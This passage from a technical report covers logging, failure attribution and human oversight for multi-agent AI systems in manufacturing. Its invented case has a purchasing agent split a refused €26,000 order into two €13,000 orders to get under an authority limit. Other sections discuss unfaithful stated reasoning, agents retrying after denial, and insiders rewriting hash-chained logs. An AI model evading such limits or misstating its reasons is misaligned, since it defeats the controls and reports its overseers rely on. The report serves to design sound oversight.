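Suppose the customer returns a cracked housing from lot L77. Entry 9 links the lot to order 8841 and shows that S2 used an old drawing. The parent column leads from entry 8 back through the purchasing agent's choice and requests to the orchestrator's task in entry 3, which cites G31. Entry 1 shows that Brandt signed that grant, so Brandt is the accountable person. The ERP system alone would have shown only the night planner's account.

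With entry 6, the reviewer can see that S2 had quoted for all 500 housings together, and that the agent split the order 24 seconds after a refusal. Without that entry, the two orders might simply reflect how S2 quotes. The reviewer still cannot tell from the log what led the model to split the order, but the company would know to change the limit.

How the logging system treats refusals therefore matters. Oswal and Cadeddu's system writes every authorisation decision to its ledger, which would preserve the refused order. But if an agent attempts a type of action that the company has not defined, the system keeps one row for that type and stores only the parameter names. This is reasonable, because agents tend to retry after a refusal and could fill the log, and nobody has yet decided which values are safe to keep. However, if the company had never defined "create purchase order" as an action,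 the log would not contain the €26,000 figure.

The log also does not show who deserves blame. Brandt may have relied on a finance manager who set the limit per order, and a buyer may have entered S2 as approved without specifying the revision. The change histories of the policy and the supplier entry would show who made each entry, if the decision record includes the versions in force that night.

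### Hash chains and what they cannot prove

Someone who wants to hide the split order could delete the refusal or change it to "timed out". A hash chain makes such changes visible. A hash function *H* turns any data into a short fixed-length value, and it is practically impossible to find different data with the same value. If *e*<sub>*i*</sub> is entry number *i* and ‖ means joining two pieces of data, each entry gets the value

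*h*<sub>*i*</sub> = *H*(*h*<sub>*i*−1</sub> ‖ *e*<sub>*i*</sub>)

with an agreed starting value *h*<sub>0</sub>. Changing entry 6 changes *h*<sub>6</sub>. Since *h*<sub>7</sub> depends on *h*<sub>6</sub>, it changes as well, and so does every later value up to *h*<sub>9</sub>. An auditor who holds a copy of the original *h*<sub>9</sub> can recompute the chain and see that it no longer matches.

Detecting a rewritten log depends on the copy, because anyone who controls the whole log can alter entry 6 and recalculate everything after it to produce a consistent chain. Digital signatures help only if that person cannot use the signing key. Oswal and Cadeddu acknowledge that in their own system, an operator with access to both the database and the signing service could rewrite the log and sign it again. Anyone holding an earlier export could detect the rewrite but not prevent it.

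The company should therefore send the latest hash regularly to somebody outside the department that runs the agents, such as an auditor or a customer. A hash made with SHA-256, a common hash function, is only 32 bytes long and reveals nothing about the entries. If the company sends the hash only at midnight, an insider has almost 22 hours to alter the record of the events of 02:13. Sending it every hour reduces that to less than an hour.

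Even a well-kept chain cannot prove that an entry was true when the system wrote it. Entry 5 correctly preserves what the agent read about S2, but that information was incomplete. The chain also cannot prove that the system recorded everything. If a fault had stopped entry 6 from reaching the log, entry 7 would have followed entry 5 and the chain would look intact.

Comparing decision records with other records can expose some omissions. Each purchase order that an agent creates should have exactly one decision record, so an order without one means that a record is missing. This check would miss the refused order, which never received a number, unless the ERP system keeps its own list of refusals. Numbering each agent's messages also helps, because a jump from 41 to 43 shows that message 42 was lost.

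An export can also mislead by leaving out an important entry, even if every entry it includes is genuine. Oswal and Cadeddu argue that an export must state the period it covers and whether it is complete, and that it must be marked incomplete if the system cannot determine this. They add that their own software once got this wrong. An agent that bypasses the logging system leaves nothing to export. Oswal and Cadeddu suggest looking for such agents by comparing the programs that hold credentials with those that appear in the company's code and deployment records.

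### Storage and running costs

Storage is cheap enough that it should rarely decide what to keep. A busy manufacturer with 600 reallocations a day, 40 events each and 2 KB per event would produce

600 × 40 × 2 KB = 48,000 KB, or 48 MB a day.

That is about 17.5 GB a year and 175 GB in ten years. The hashes add less than 1 MB a day.

Language models increase the total because the record should contain the text they received. If five of the 40 events are model calls with 80 KB of text each (roughly 20,000 tokens), they add 240 MB a day. This brings the total to about 105 GB a year, or a little over 1 TB in ten years, which fits on one ordinary disk. Much of that text is repeated instructions, so a company can store each version once and refer to it by its hash.

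The burden on the agents is harder to estimate. An ordinary computer can easily hash and sign the 24,000 daily entries, which average one every 3.6 seconds. Checking authority before each action is a greater burden because the agent has to wait. Oswal and Cadeddu list three drawbacks of their design: the check delays every request, each agent program needs a small companion program to handle its identity, and the agents cannot act if the checking service is down. Four of the design's five components run in private pilots, but the paper describes the design and its status without evaluating it, so a manufacturer would have to measure the delay on its own systems.

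The third drawback could be serious at 02:10, when a network fault might disable both the cell and the checking service. During an outage, a company could let agents move work between pre-approved cells, store the entries locally and add them to the chain later. It could still block purchases, which are harder to undo.

### The two logging standards

Two technical standards are meant to spell out the EU AI Act's logging duties. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard, sets out how AI systems should log events, and prEN 18229-1, a European one, relates those logs to the Act. Adam Leon Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, describes this as a deliberate division of labour that avoids developing the same material twice. Following a European standard gives a provider a presumption of conformity with the Act, but only after the EU cites the standard in its Official Journal.

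Neither ISO/IEC 24970 nor prEN 18229-1 was final when Smith wrote in June 2026. ISO/IEC 24970 had just become a final draft, and StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* still lists it as one. National standards bodies began commenting on prEN 18229-1 on 28 May 2026, more than 15 months after the due date. The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) plans to publish it on 30 May 2027, about six months before the Act's duties for worker-allocation systems begin. Another delay of the same length would push publication into the second half of 2028.

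CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the draft of ISO/IEC 24970 released for comment in November 2025, lists five typical components of a log entry: time, source, event type, data and severity level. Authority is not among them, so a provider would have to record the grant of authority and its limit in the data component. The draft covers multi-agent systems to some extent, since it includes decision handoffs between AI systems among the possible sources of log data. Systems must make connections between events traceable, but only where this is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the intended purpose and technically feasible.

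The draft's documentation requirements are more demanding. The provider must justify its criteria for choosing which events to log, specify the data structures, and explain what happens if the log's memory is full. It must also specify how the system interacts with human controllers. A manufacturer buying agents could usefully ask the vendor for this material now.

CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the May 2026 draft of prEN 18229-1, interprets traceability under Article 12 as being able to reconstruct from the logs how a system was functioning. The reconstruction must let an authority or the provider verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. This is narrower than decision traceability. In the brake-housing case, such a log could show that version 2.7 of the purchasing agent was working normally and buying parts, as intended,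 but the definition would not require the log to lead to Brandt.

The draft goes further than the Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs. If a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm, the provider must ensure that logs last until people can identify the harm and attribute it. The draft also defines an event to include an expected change that does not occur. An approval that never arrived would therefore count as an event, which is helpful because missing approvals are easy to overlook in a log of things that happened.

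This draft is titled simply "Logging", but ISS (2025) lists an earlier version of Part 1 that also covered transparency and human oversight. CEN's committee has since divided the material into three parts, and oversight is now in Part 3, prEN 18229-3. DIN, the German standards body, published that draft in August 2026 as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), with comments due by 7 October.

Part 3 groups oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. The first corresponds to later review and the other two to live supervision. Prior approval has no separate category. Part 3 also covers the time available to react, cases where real-time human intervention is technically impossible, overload, and tests for automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output too readily. All of these apply to a four-minute reallocation. A separate international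 draft, ISO/IEC 42105, offers guidance on human oversight, according to DIN's *Information technology* (2025).

Splitting the subject makes each part easier to finish, but it creates a risk if companies implement the parts separately. An engineer may build the log from Part 1 while someone else designs the supervisor's screen from Part 3. The approval record then has to connect the two by including the plan the supervisor saw, how long it was on the screen and what the supervisor decided.

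### Logs in several companies

S2 has its own agents and log, and the brake-housing company has no right to inspect either unless the contract grants it. Lotfi and Karim explain that with A2A, a company that delegates a task receives only the result and cannot see the other agent's model, memory or tools.

The two companies can still agree on what they sent each other. When the purchasing agent sends a drawing, S2's system could return a signed receipt containing the file's hash. If they later disagree about whether the drawing was revision C or D, each can hash the two files and compare the results with the receipt. This would settle the dispute over instructions described earlier without either company having to open the rest of its log. The contract should specify the receipts, the shared identifiers and how long both sides keep them, because otherwise S2 could delete its half of these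 records in good faith.

Companies are reluctant to disclose more than this because they want to protect trade secrets. The purchasing agent's log contains S3's price, which S2 would like to know. Hashing the price alone does not protect it. There are only 10,000 possible prices between €0.01 and €100.00, so S2 could hash them all in well under a second and find the match. Appending a long random number to the price before hashing prevents this, and the company can reveal the number to an auditor if necessary.

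A company may also need to prove that one entry belongs to the log without showing the others. It can do this with a hash tree, hashing the entries in pairs, then the results in pairs, until one value remains. To prove that an entry is among the day's 24,000, it discloses only that entry and about 15 hashes (480 bytes). The auditor recomputes the final value and compares it with the copy received that day. Public registers of website certificates have worked this way for years.

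Neither technique helps if a supplier refuses to cooperate or goes bankrupt. The company should therefore log everything it sends or receives, including the full text of each message, and treat the supplier's log as additional evidence.

### Employees in the log

A decision record needs to name the person who granted the authority and anyone who approved the action, but it does not need the scrap rate of the operator on shift at cell B. EU data protection law requires companies to limit personal data to what they need for a stated purpose, and in Germany a works council has a say in technical systems that can monitor employees' performance.

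The time a planner spends on each approval would show whether prior approval was a real check, but it also records how quickly the planner works. A company could restrict access to these times, report them only for groups, and agree in writing not to use them in appraisals. Planners who expect to be judged by the log have a reason to leave a plan on the screen for two minutes without reading it, which would make the data worthless.

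Hash chains complicate deletion, because removing a name from an old entry breaks the chain. The usual solution is to record a random code instead of the name and keep the list matching codes to names elsewhere, with restricted access. Deleting a line from that list makes the entry anonymous, or nearly so, and leaves the chain intact. The company would have to keep Brandt's line for as long as it may need to explain the S2 orders, because without it the trace would lead to a code that no longer identifies him.

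### Clocks that disagree

Suppose S2's clock runs 90 seconds slow. The ERP system sends order 8841 at 02:13:09, and S2 accepts it one second later but stamps the acceptance 02:11:40. In a log sorted by time, S2 appears to accept the order before the purchasing agent has chosen a supplier. An investigator who didn't know about the clock error might suspect a private arrangement.

Computers in one plant can usually keep their clocks within a fraction of a second of each other by checking a common time server, but the company cannot set S2's clock. Parent identifiers establish the sequence of events more dependably than timestamps. S2's acceptance contains the number of order 8841, so it must have come after that order, whatever its timestamp.

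For events without such a direct link, each system can keep a simple counter, as Leslie Lamport proposed in 1978. The system adds one for every event and includes the counter's value in every message it sends. A system that receives a message sets its own counter to one more than the larger of the two values. If the ERP system sends the order with counter 57 while S2's counter is at 12, S2 records the receipt as 58. An effect therefore always has a higher number than its cause. Unrelated events can also have different numbers, so a higher number does not prove a causal link, and the counter cannot show which of two independent bids came first.

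Timestamps are still needed for deadlines and for comparing the log with events outside it, such as a telephone call. In ISO/IEC 24970, CEN asks for timestamps as accurate as the type of event and the purpose of the system require, and the provider has to justify its choice. The time zone also has to be clear. On the last Sunday in October, clocks in most of Europe go back from 03:00 to 02:00, so 02:10 occurs twice that night. If the cell failed then, a log in local time without a time zone could place the refused order an hour away from the two orders that replaced it.

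## Tests of whether a log reveals which agent caused a failure

Even a complete, correctly ordered decision record can leave an investigator unsure which agent caused a bad outcome. Failure attribution is the task of identifying, from the full trace of a failed multi-agent run, the responsible agent and the step at which it made the decisive mistake. Researchers have tested it mainly on web research, software and mathematics. The best language models of 2026 usually identify the right agent in these tests but often miss the right step.

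### One order, three possible culprits

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, defined the decisive mistake by asking what would have happened without it. Let *Z*(τ) be 1 if the run with trace τ failed and 0 if it succeeded. Take a mistake by agent *i* at step *t*, replace it with a correct action, keep everything before it, and let the later steps adjust. This gives a new trace, τ<sub>*i*,*t*</sub>. The mistake is decisive if

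*Z*(τ) = 1 and *Z*(τ<sub>*i*,*t*</sub>) = 0.

If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts. This sounds precise, but it can give more than one answer when two agents err together. Take an invented variant of the S2 order:

1. The orchestrator asks the purchasing agent for 500 housings by 18:00 but leaves out the current drawing revision, D.
2. The purchasing agent chooses S2 and attaches revision C from its stored notes, without looking up the current drawing.
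3. A checking agent finds that the quantity and deadline match the task, and releases the order.
4. S2 machines 500 housings to revision C.

If the orchestrator had specified revision D, the later actions would also have been correct under Zhang and colleagues' assumption, which makes step 1 decisive. But the purchasing agent might have attached its stored drawing anyway, and the checking agent would have released the order because it compares only quantities and deadlines. In that case, correcting step 1 would not prevent the failure, and the earliest correction that would is in step 2.

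Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, instead look for the earliest step at which failure became inevitable. If a later agent was responsible for catching a mistake, they attribute the failure to that agent. Here that would be the checking agent in step 3, if its job included catching wrong drawings.

The log is the same in all three cases, but which agent caused the failure depends on what the agents would have done otherwise and what their jobs were. A company that buys agents from several vendors should choose a criterion before a failure, because afterwards each vendor will prefer the one that clears its own agent.

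### The Who&When benchmark

Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems for their benchmark, Who&When. An algorithm assembled all the systems except Magentic-One, which was built by hand. The systems had to answer questions that required tasks such as searching the web and reading files. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the responsible agent and decisive step in each log. They were unsure about 15–30% of their labels and settled these by discussion.

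The researchers then asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to find the mistakes using one of three methods. It either read the whole log at once, went through it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half of the log that seemed to contain the mistake. Reading the whole log identified the responsible agent most accurately, at 53.5% on average. Going step by step was the most accurate way to find the step where the mistake occurred, but it averaged only 14.2%. On the logs from algorithm-built systems, reading the whole log found the right step less often than random guessing. Accuracy in finding the step fell to nearly zero in the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps.

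Each method's answers, totalled across all the Magentic-One logs, correctly identified the agent that most often caused failures. A manufacturer with hundreds of failed reallocations could therefore use automated attribution to decide which agent to repair first, even if it could not rely on the result for a particular order.

### Better results in 2026

Newer models do much better on the same benchmark. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) instead trained a small specialised model on 3,208 traces from coding, mathematics and general tasks.

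| Study | Test material | Best accuracy for agent | Best accuracy for step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Who&When, average of all settings | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Who&When, algorithm-built systems | 66.7% | 52.4% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Who&When, hand-built system | 82.1% | 39.3% |
| Chen and colleagues | 220 traces with full inputs, no replay | 65.9% | 30.3% |
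| Jiang and colleagues | 790 traces from the same collection as the training data | 81.0% | 63.3% |
| Jiang and colleagues | Who&When, specialised model combined with DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 67.4% | 43.5% |

The rows are not directly comparable because the traces and criteria differ, and the two figures within a row may come from different models. The samples can also be small. The percentages for the hand-built system are consistent with a set of 28 logs, so one log changes the result by 3.6 percentage points. Still, the rise in accuracy at identifying the step, from 14% to between 39% and 52%, is too large to dismiss. An investigator could reasonably use such a model to decide where to start reading, but even at identifying the agent it is wrong in roughly one case in five, which is far too often to support a finding against a supplier or an employee.

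The specialised model transferred poorly to Who&When. When Jiang and colleagues applied it alone, without further training, its accuracy fell to 46% for the agent and 20% for the step. Its predictions were more useful as input to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a general language model, which found the right step in 22% of cases by itself and in 43% with them.

The most useful result for log design comes from Chen and colleagues, who compared traces containing only the agents' outputs with traces that also included each agent's inputs and a description of the system. With the same method, the full traces raised accuracy from 54% to 66% in identifying the agent at fault and from 17% to 30% in identifying the step at fault. Inputs mattered most for identifying the step, where accuracy was 19% with the description but without the inputs. This directly supports storing what each agent read. The models tested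 date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones would probably score higher on both kinds of trace.

Early mistakes were particularly hard to find in Chen and colleagues' traces from Magentic-One. Accuracy in identifying the decisive step was 8% when it came in the first third of the run and 52% when it came in the last third. An early planning error, such as an orchestrator omitting a drawing revision, may have no visible effect until much later.

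### How far experts agree

Some of the models' apparent errors may be errors in the labels. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 Who&When cases in *DoVer* and considered the label uncertain in 14. In seven of these, they found no clear error at the labelled step. GPT-5 agreed with the label in only 7% of the uncertain cases, compared with 53% of the others.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that there is often no single correct answer about what caused a failure. Three experts independently marked every step they thought contributed to failure in 289 logs. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, 16% were marked by all three and 56% by only one. Asking for every faulty step probably produces more disagreement than asking for the worst one, but the result is still a strong reason not to rely on one investigator. The paper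 recommends combining answers from different developers' models, which matched the experts' rankings better than repeated answers from one model.

Experts seem to agree more readily on the kind of failure. The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), by Cemri and colleagues, has 14 types of failure in three groups: faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of the result. According to *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026), they developed it from 150 traces with the help of expert annotators, whose agreement had a kappa of 0.88. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

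κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed rate of agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the rate expected by chance. If two annotators would agree half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.88 means that they agreed 94% of the time. Chen and colleagues report 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step on a similar scale, but with different traces and annotators.

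*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports that a language model labelled the MAST dataset's 1,642 traces, which come from seven software frameworks. The kappa of 0.88 measures agreement among experts and does not cover the whole dataset, so it does not guarantee that the model's labels are as good as the experts'.

Classifying a failure also does not identify the agent that caused it. The invented S2 order could belong to all three MAST groups, because the task template had no field for the revision, the orchestrator did not pass the revision on, and the checking agent tested too little. For this reason, *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels for one failure. A manufacturer may find a list of three weaknesses to fix more useful than the name of one agent.

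### Whether to believe an agent's stated reasons

An investigator who reads an agent's own explanation may not learn why it acted. *Position* (2026) points out that nothing guarantees that a model's written reasoning matches the process that produced its decision. Suppose the purchasing agent's log contains the sentence "I split the order to match S2's batch size." That is a plausible reason for two orders of €13,000, but it may be false.

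*Lie to Me* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers cut a model's written reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it to see whether the model's answer changed. If the answer stays the same after most of the reasoning is removed, it probably did not depend on that reasoning. In other experiments, researchers plant a hint in the question. If the model changes its answer to the hinted one, the hint evidently influenced it, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

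*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested models with planted hints. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases on average and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are now old, and newer ones may mention such hints more often. *Lie to Me* also cites a study in which three models trained to reason at length were substantially more faithful than ordinary models, but that study used only one type of hint and one multiple-choice exam. None of these tests involved purchasing or scheduling.

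A company can run a similar check on its own agents with the method *Position* outlines. In the earlier log, the purchasing agent rejected S3, which was cheaper but could not deliver until 20:00. If the agent explains that S3 was too late, the company can change S3's delivery time to 16:00 in a test copy and ask again. The agent should now prefer S3. If it still chooses S2, something other than delivery time influenced the choice.

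Agreement with experts is weaker evidence than such a test. Most of the models that In and colleagues tested explained failures in much the same way as the human annotators. The explanations were therefore sensible, but a model can give a sensible explanation that had no part in its decision.

A logged explanation therefore deserves much less weight than logged inputs and actions. It is most useful for suggesting what to investigate, and a damaging explanation is more informative than an innocent one. If the purchasing agent had written that two smaller orders would avoid the €20,000 limit, the company would have strong grounds to suspect that the agent split the order to get around the control. If the agent cites only batch sizes, the company still has to account for the refused €26,000 order in the log.

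### Replaying the decision

An investigator can change one step and run the agents again instead of asking an agent why it acted. Ma and colleagues automated this with DoVer, software that saves the system's state after each step of a run. If the run fails, a language model proposes where it went wrong, edits the orchestrator's plan or message at that point, and restarts the agents from there. The researchers ran the agents three times with each edit and counted the proposed cause as confirmed if at least two runs succeeded.

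On three sets of web and file tasks, replaying runs with an edited instruction confirmed 15%, 16% and 35% of the proposed causes. Between 29% and 67% of the tests were inconclusive, often because the agents did not carry out the edited instruction. One edit told an agent to jump to the bottom of a web page, but the agent had no tool to do so. Ma and colleagues also found that several different edits could repair the same failure, as in the invented S2 order. In Chen and colleagues' tests, replay raised accuracy in identifying the faulty step from 30% to only 33%.

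Because a language model's choices vary between runs, some edits will appear to work by chance. If an unedited rerun would succeed with probability *p*, an edit that has no effect will succeed in at least two of three reruns with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. For *p* = 0.3, about 22% of such edits would appear to confirm a false cause. The investigator should therefore rerun the original version several times as well and compare the success rates.

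Factories also make replay harder because their state changes. By the next morning, a mechanic may have repaired the machining cell and S2 may have sold its free capacity. A fair replay would have to give the agents the responses they received at 02:12. The decision record can supply these as long as the agents send the same queries. But if the edited run leads the purchasing agent to request a bid from a fourth supplier, no recorded response exists, and a simulation has to generate one. The replay must also be unable to send real orders.

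Companies have to prepare for replay before an incident. Ma and colleagues could not use the published logs from Who&When and MAST because these contained the agents' messages but not the saved state. A vendor may also have withdrawn the model version by the time a customer complains. Even a perfect replay ends with the purchase order, so it can show that a different instruction would have led to revision D, but not that the housing would then have survived.

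### From web tasks to factory data

None of the attribution benchmarks described here contains traces from a factory or supply chain. Ma and colleagues did not test long-running live systems or safety-critical work, and In and colleagues tested only general assistant tasks, leaving specialised fields to future work. Manufacturers should therefore not assume that Opus 5 would identify the right agent in 82% of failures in their own systems.

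These benchmarks differ from a factory mainly in that they contain only failures caused by an agent or another part of the software. In a factory, a housing may crack because of a flaw in the casting, or because a buyer entered S2 as approved without a revision. A method that must always name an agent will name one in these cases too. The benchmark tasks also have known correct answers, which help with attribution. Without them, step accuracy in Chen and colleagues' tests fell from 30% to 26%. A factory may learn that a reallocation failed only months later, when a part breaks.

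In other respects, factory data should be easier to work with than web pages, which can be ambiguous. A drawing is either revision C or revision D, and an ERP refusal has a time and a reason. Ordinary software could check each entry in the record against such facts before a language model reads any of it. This might be enough for many failures, including the S2 order.

Köhle and colleagues introduced the faults in their simulated factory themselves, so they knew the causes. A manufacturer could build a similar test by putting an outdated approval into some simulated runs, a faulty casting into others and a badly worded instruction into the rest. Human or automated investigators would then receive the logs without knowing which fault was present. Their score should include how often they correctly conclude that no agent was at fault. The company would need to run this test with its own agents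 and log format, because the specialised model transferred poorly to Who&When.

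## How well people supervise automated plans, and which oversight designs follow

The night planner had four minutes and probably other work to do, while an investigator can spend days on a log. There appear to be no published field studies of people supervising agents that reallocate production. The closest evidence comes from shops and warehouses, where staff have overridden automated instructions for years, and from programmers who approve the actions of coding agents. It suggests that people can improve on a system when they have information it lacks, but soon stop checking if they have to approve many requests in a row.

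### When overrides help

In many supermarkets, software proposes an order for each product and the store manager can change it. Van Donselaar and colleagues (2010), in *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, studied orders, shipments and sales for 19,417 item-store combinations in five stores of one chain. Managers consistently moved orders from busy days to quieter ones. The software ignored the cost of handling goods in the store and the extra sales from fuller shelves, and the regressions suggest that managers improved on it by considering both. The researchers then built the managers' habits into a new ordering method, which spread the work more evenly than the managers had, with similar average stock.

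*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) found that when merchants at a retailer of car spare parts overrode a data-driven decision tool, they significantly reduced the profitability of its decisions overall. For products whose sales were still growing, however, the merchants did better than the tool. This may be because new products have little sales history for software to learn from. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a summary of research at a large retailer, also reports that managers improved forecasts when data were scarce or conditions uncertain, but could make them worse when they were under pressure from stakeholders or had the wrong incentives.

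In Alibaba's warehouses, software tells packers which box to use and in which order to pack the items. Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*, found that packers deviated from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, which increased packing time. They distinguish information deviations, in which the worker knows something the algorithm does not and may have a better solution, from complexity deviations, in which the worker finds the instruction hard to understand or carry out. They then randomly assigned orders to the original algorithm or to a new one that anticipated such deviations. For the packages it targeted, the new algorithm cut the rate at which packers switched to a larger box from 29.5% to 23.8%, and packing time by 4.5%.

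A company can't know a planner's reasoning well enough to tell the two kinds apart, but it may be able to identify situations in which overrides usually go wrong. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* examines orders for perishable goods at a European supermarket chain. Managers reduced the proposed order in about 21% of cases if the product had recently sold out, compared with 15% otherwise. A product that has sold out would seem to need a larger order, but managers probably mistook sales before the shelf emptied for total demand. Their reductions made another stockout more likely. In a simulation, blocking reductions after a recent stockout prevented many of these shortages at little extra inventory cost.

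A manufacturer could do something similar by asking planners to select a reason for each override and comparing the results after a few months. But planners may have had less chance than store managers to learn from their mistakes. A store manager can see an empty shelf the next day, while a planner who approves an outdated drawing may hear about it a year later, if at all.

### Approving without checking

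Planners can also err by failing to correct a bad plan. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated data using suggestions labelled as coming from AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they viewed AI favourably. An approval screen that needs one click to accept and a written explanation to refuse therefore encourages planners to accept the plan.

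*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares people at the United States Military Academy with the general public. Participants made an identification themselves before an AI system advised them. The study counted switching to follow incorrect advice as automation bias, and reports rates of 3.9% in one group and 9.0% in the other. These rates are fairly low, perhaps because participants had to form an opinion first. A planner who sees the agents' plan before thinking about the problem skips that step, and so may be more prone to automation bias.

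Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, a coding agent that asks permission before certain actions, approve 97% of its requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate is not in itself a sign of carelessness. Anthropic therefore also commissioned a study with 1,053 paid testers. In each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no harm. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

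Anthropic sells Claude Code and used these results to justify replacing most requests with the automated check. The testers also worked in a test environment where none of their own work was at risk, so programmers may be more careful with their own projects. But these limitations don't easily explain the decline during a session, because both applied from the first request to the last.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some users who reject a plan presumably just want a different approach, but the gap suggests that people pay more attention to a whole plan than to each step. The night planner should therefore see the complete reallocation once instead of a separate request for each order and machine.

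Other evidence from software work points to fatigue and poor information. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports that software practitioners gave up reviewing agents' actions because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports about agents and computer files, user review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 reports the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. (A few reports involved both.)

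Experienced users of Claude Code seem to move from approving actions in advance towards supervising them live, rather than simply becoming careless. New users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Experienced users do this more often, but they also interrupt the agent more often, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes. A planner can supervise a reallocation live only if it takes long enough to interrupt.

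### How much a person can review

The busy manufacturer in the earlier storage estimate made 600 reallocations a day. If a person spends four minutes on each, the company needs

600 × 4 = 2,400 minutes, or 40 hours of review a day.

That is a full working day for five people. If only 6% of the reallocations, or 36, go to a person, they take 2.4 hours.

Even 2.4 hours may be too low, because the selected cases are the difficult ones. A proper check of the S2 plan could take an hour. If six of the 36 cases need an hour each and the other 30 need four minutes each, the total rises to eight hours. Reallocations also tend to come in groups. If a power cut causes ten at once and one planner spends four minutes on each, the last one waits 36 minutes before the planner opens it.

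The reduced load is worthwhile only if the 6% contains most of the bad plans. Suppose a company sends every plan to reviewers, who notice and stop only 14% of the bad ones because of the volume. If its rules instead select 6% of plans that include 70% of the bad ones, and reviewers with more time notice half of these, the company stops 0.7 × 0.5 = 35%. If the 6% were chosen at random, the same reviewers would stop only 3%. These figures are illustrative, but they show that the selection rules matter at least as much as the reviewers.

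Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is reliable for the first 25 actions and then gradually gets worse. When the reviewer checked every action, 57% of the dangerous actions got through. Under the best setting, the reviewer checked 64% of actions and 42% of the dangerous ones got through. This result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, so it supports the case for selective review but gives no figure that a factory could use.

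### Authority limits for related orders

If the limit applies to the sum of related orders, the two S2 orders count as one order of €26,000. The ERP system can link them because both belong to task T1.

A company needs more than one definition of "related orders". If it adds up orders only within a task, the orchestrator can open a second task for the same delivery, and the two tasks' orders won't be counted together. The company should also keep a total for each supplier and for each night. A total that resets at midnight would allow €13,000 at 23:55 and another €13,000 at 00:05, which a rolling 24-hour total would catch. However, if the company groups too many orders together, a busy night may use up the limit by 01:00, and every later order, even a routine one, will have to wait for a person.

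The limit also has to hold when an agent retries. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents are designed to look for another way when a user denies them permission. This is useful when a machine is busy but harmful when the refusal was meant as a control. After the ERP system has refused a purchase for T1, it should send every further purchase for T1 to a person, even if the new order is small.

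Even a well-designed limit often leaves the decision to whoever answers the agent's request. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants wrote 140 rules for what an agent could do. Only 26 settled a decision in advance, and the rest left it until the agent asked. Agents under these rules carried out 148 actions that went beyond their task, and users had approved 133 of them. If a company already bars agents from ordering from suppliers that lack a current approval, it should block such orders automatically instead of asking a planner about each one.

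### Tiers by reversibility and consequence

Cost is a poor measure of some risks, because a cheap housing can cause a brake to fail. A company can also sort reallocations by how easily it can reverse them and how much harm they could do.

| Reallocation | Can the company undo it? | Possible harm | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between two cells approved for the part, before set-up | Yes | Lost time | Later review of a sample |
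| To a supplier approved for the current drawing, within the limit | Until the first cut | Excess cost | Short delay before release, so that a person can intervene |
| To a supplier whose approval is missing or unclear | Until the first cut | Unapproved or defective parts | Prior approval |
| Change to a machine's safety settings | Not after an injury | Injury | Agents have no access |

This approach directs attention to cases where later review would come too late. Nannini and colleagues similarly argue that, for high-risk systems, reviewing an action afterwards is not enough if it is irreversible and would leave an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. They would set the level of oversight separately for each action, based on its type and live data.

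Live data matter because reversibility changes over time. For the S2 orders, a fixed label such as "purchase order: reversible" would have been wrong by morning. Somebody also has to maintain the categories, and one incorrect category may let hundreds of reallocations through. An unclassified action should go into a strict tier until a person has assessed it.

### Frozen periods

Production planners have long frozen the earliest part of the schedule, because the material may already be at the machine and the operator may have set up the tools. With a frozen period of eight hours, nobody may change a job due to start within the next eight hours unless a named manager agrees.

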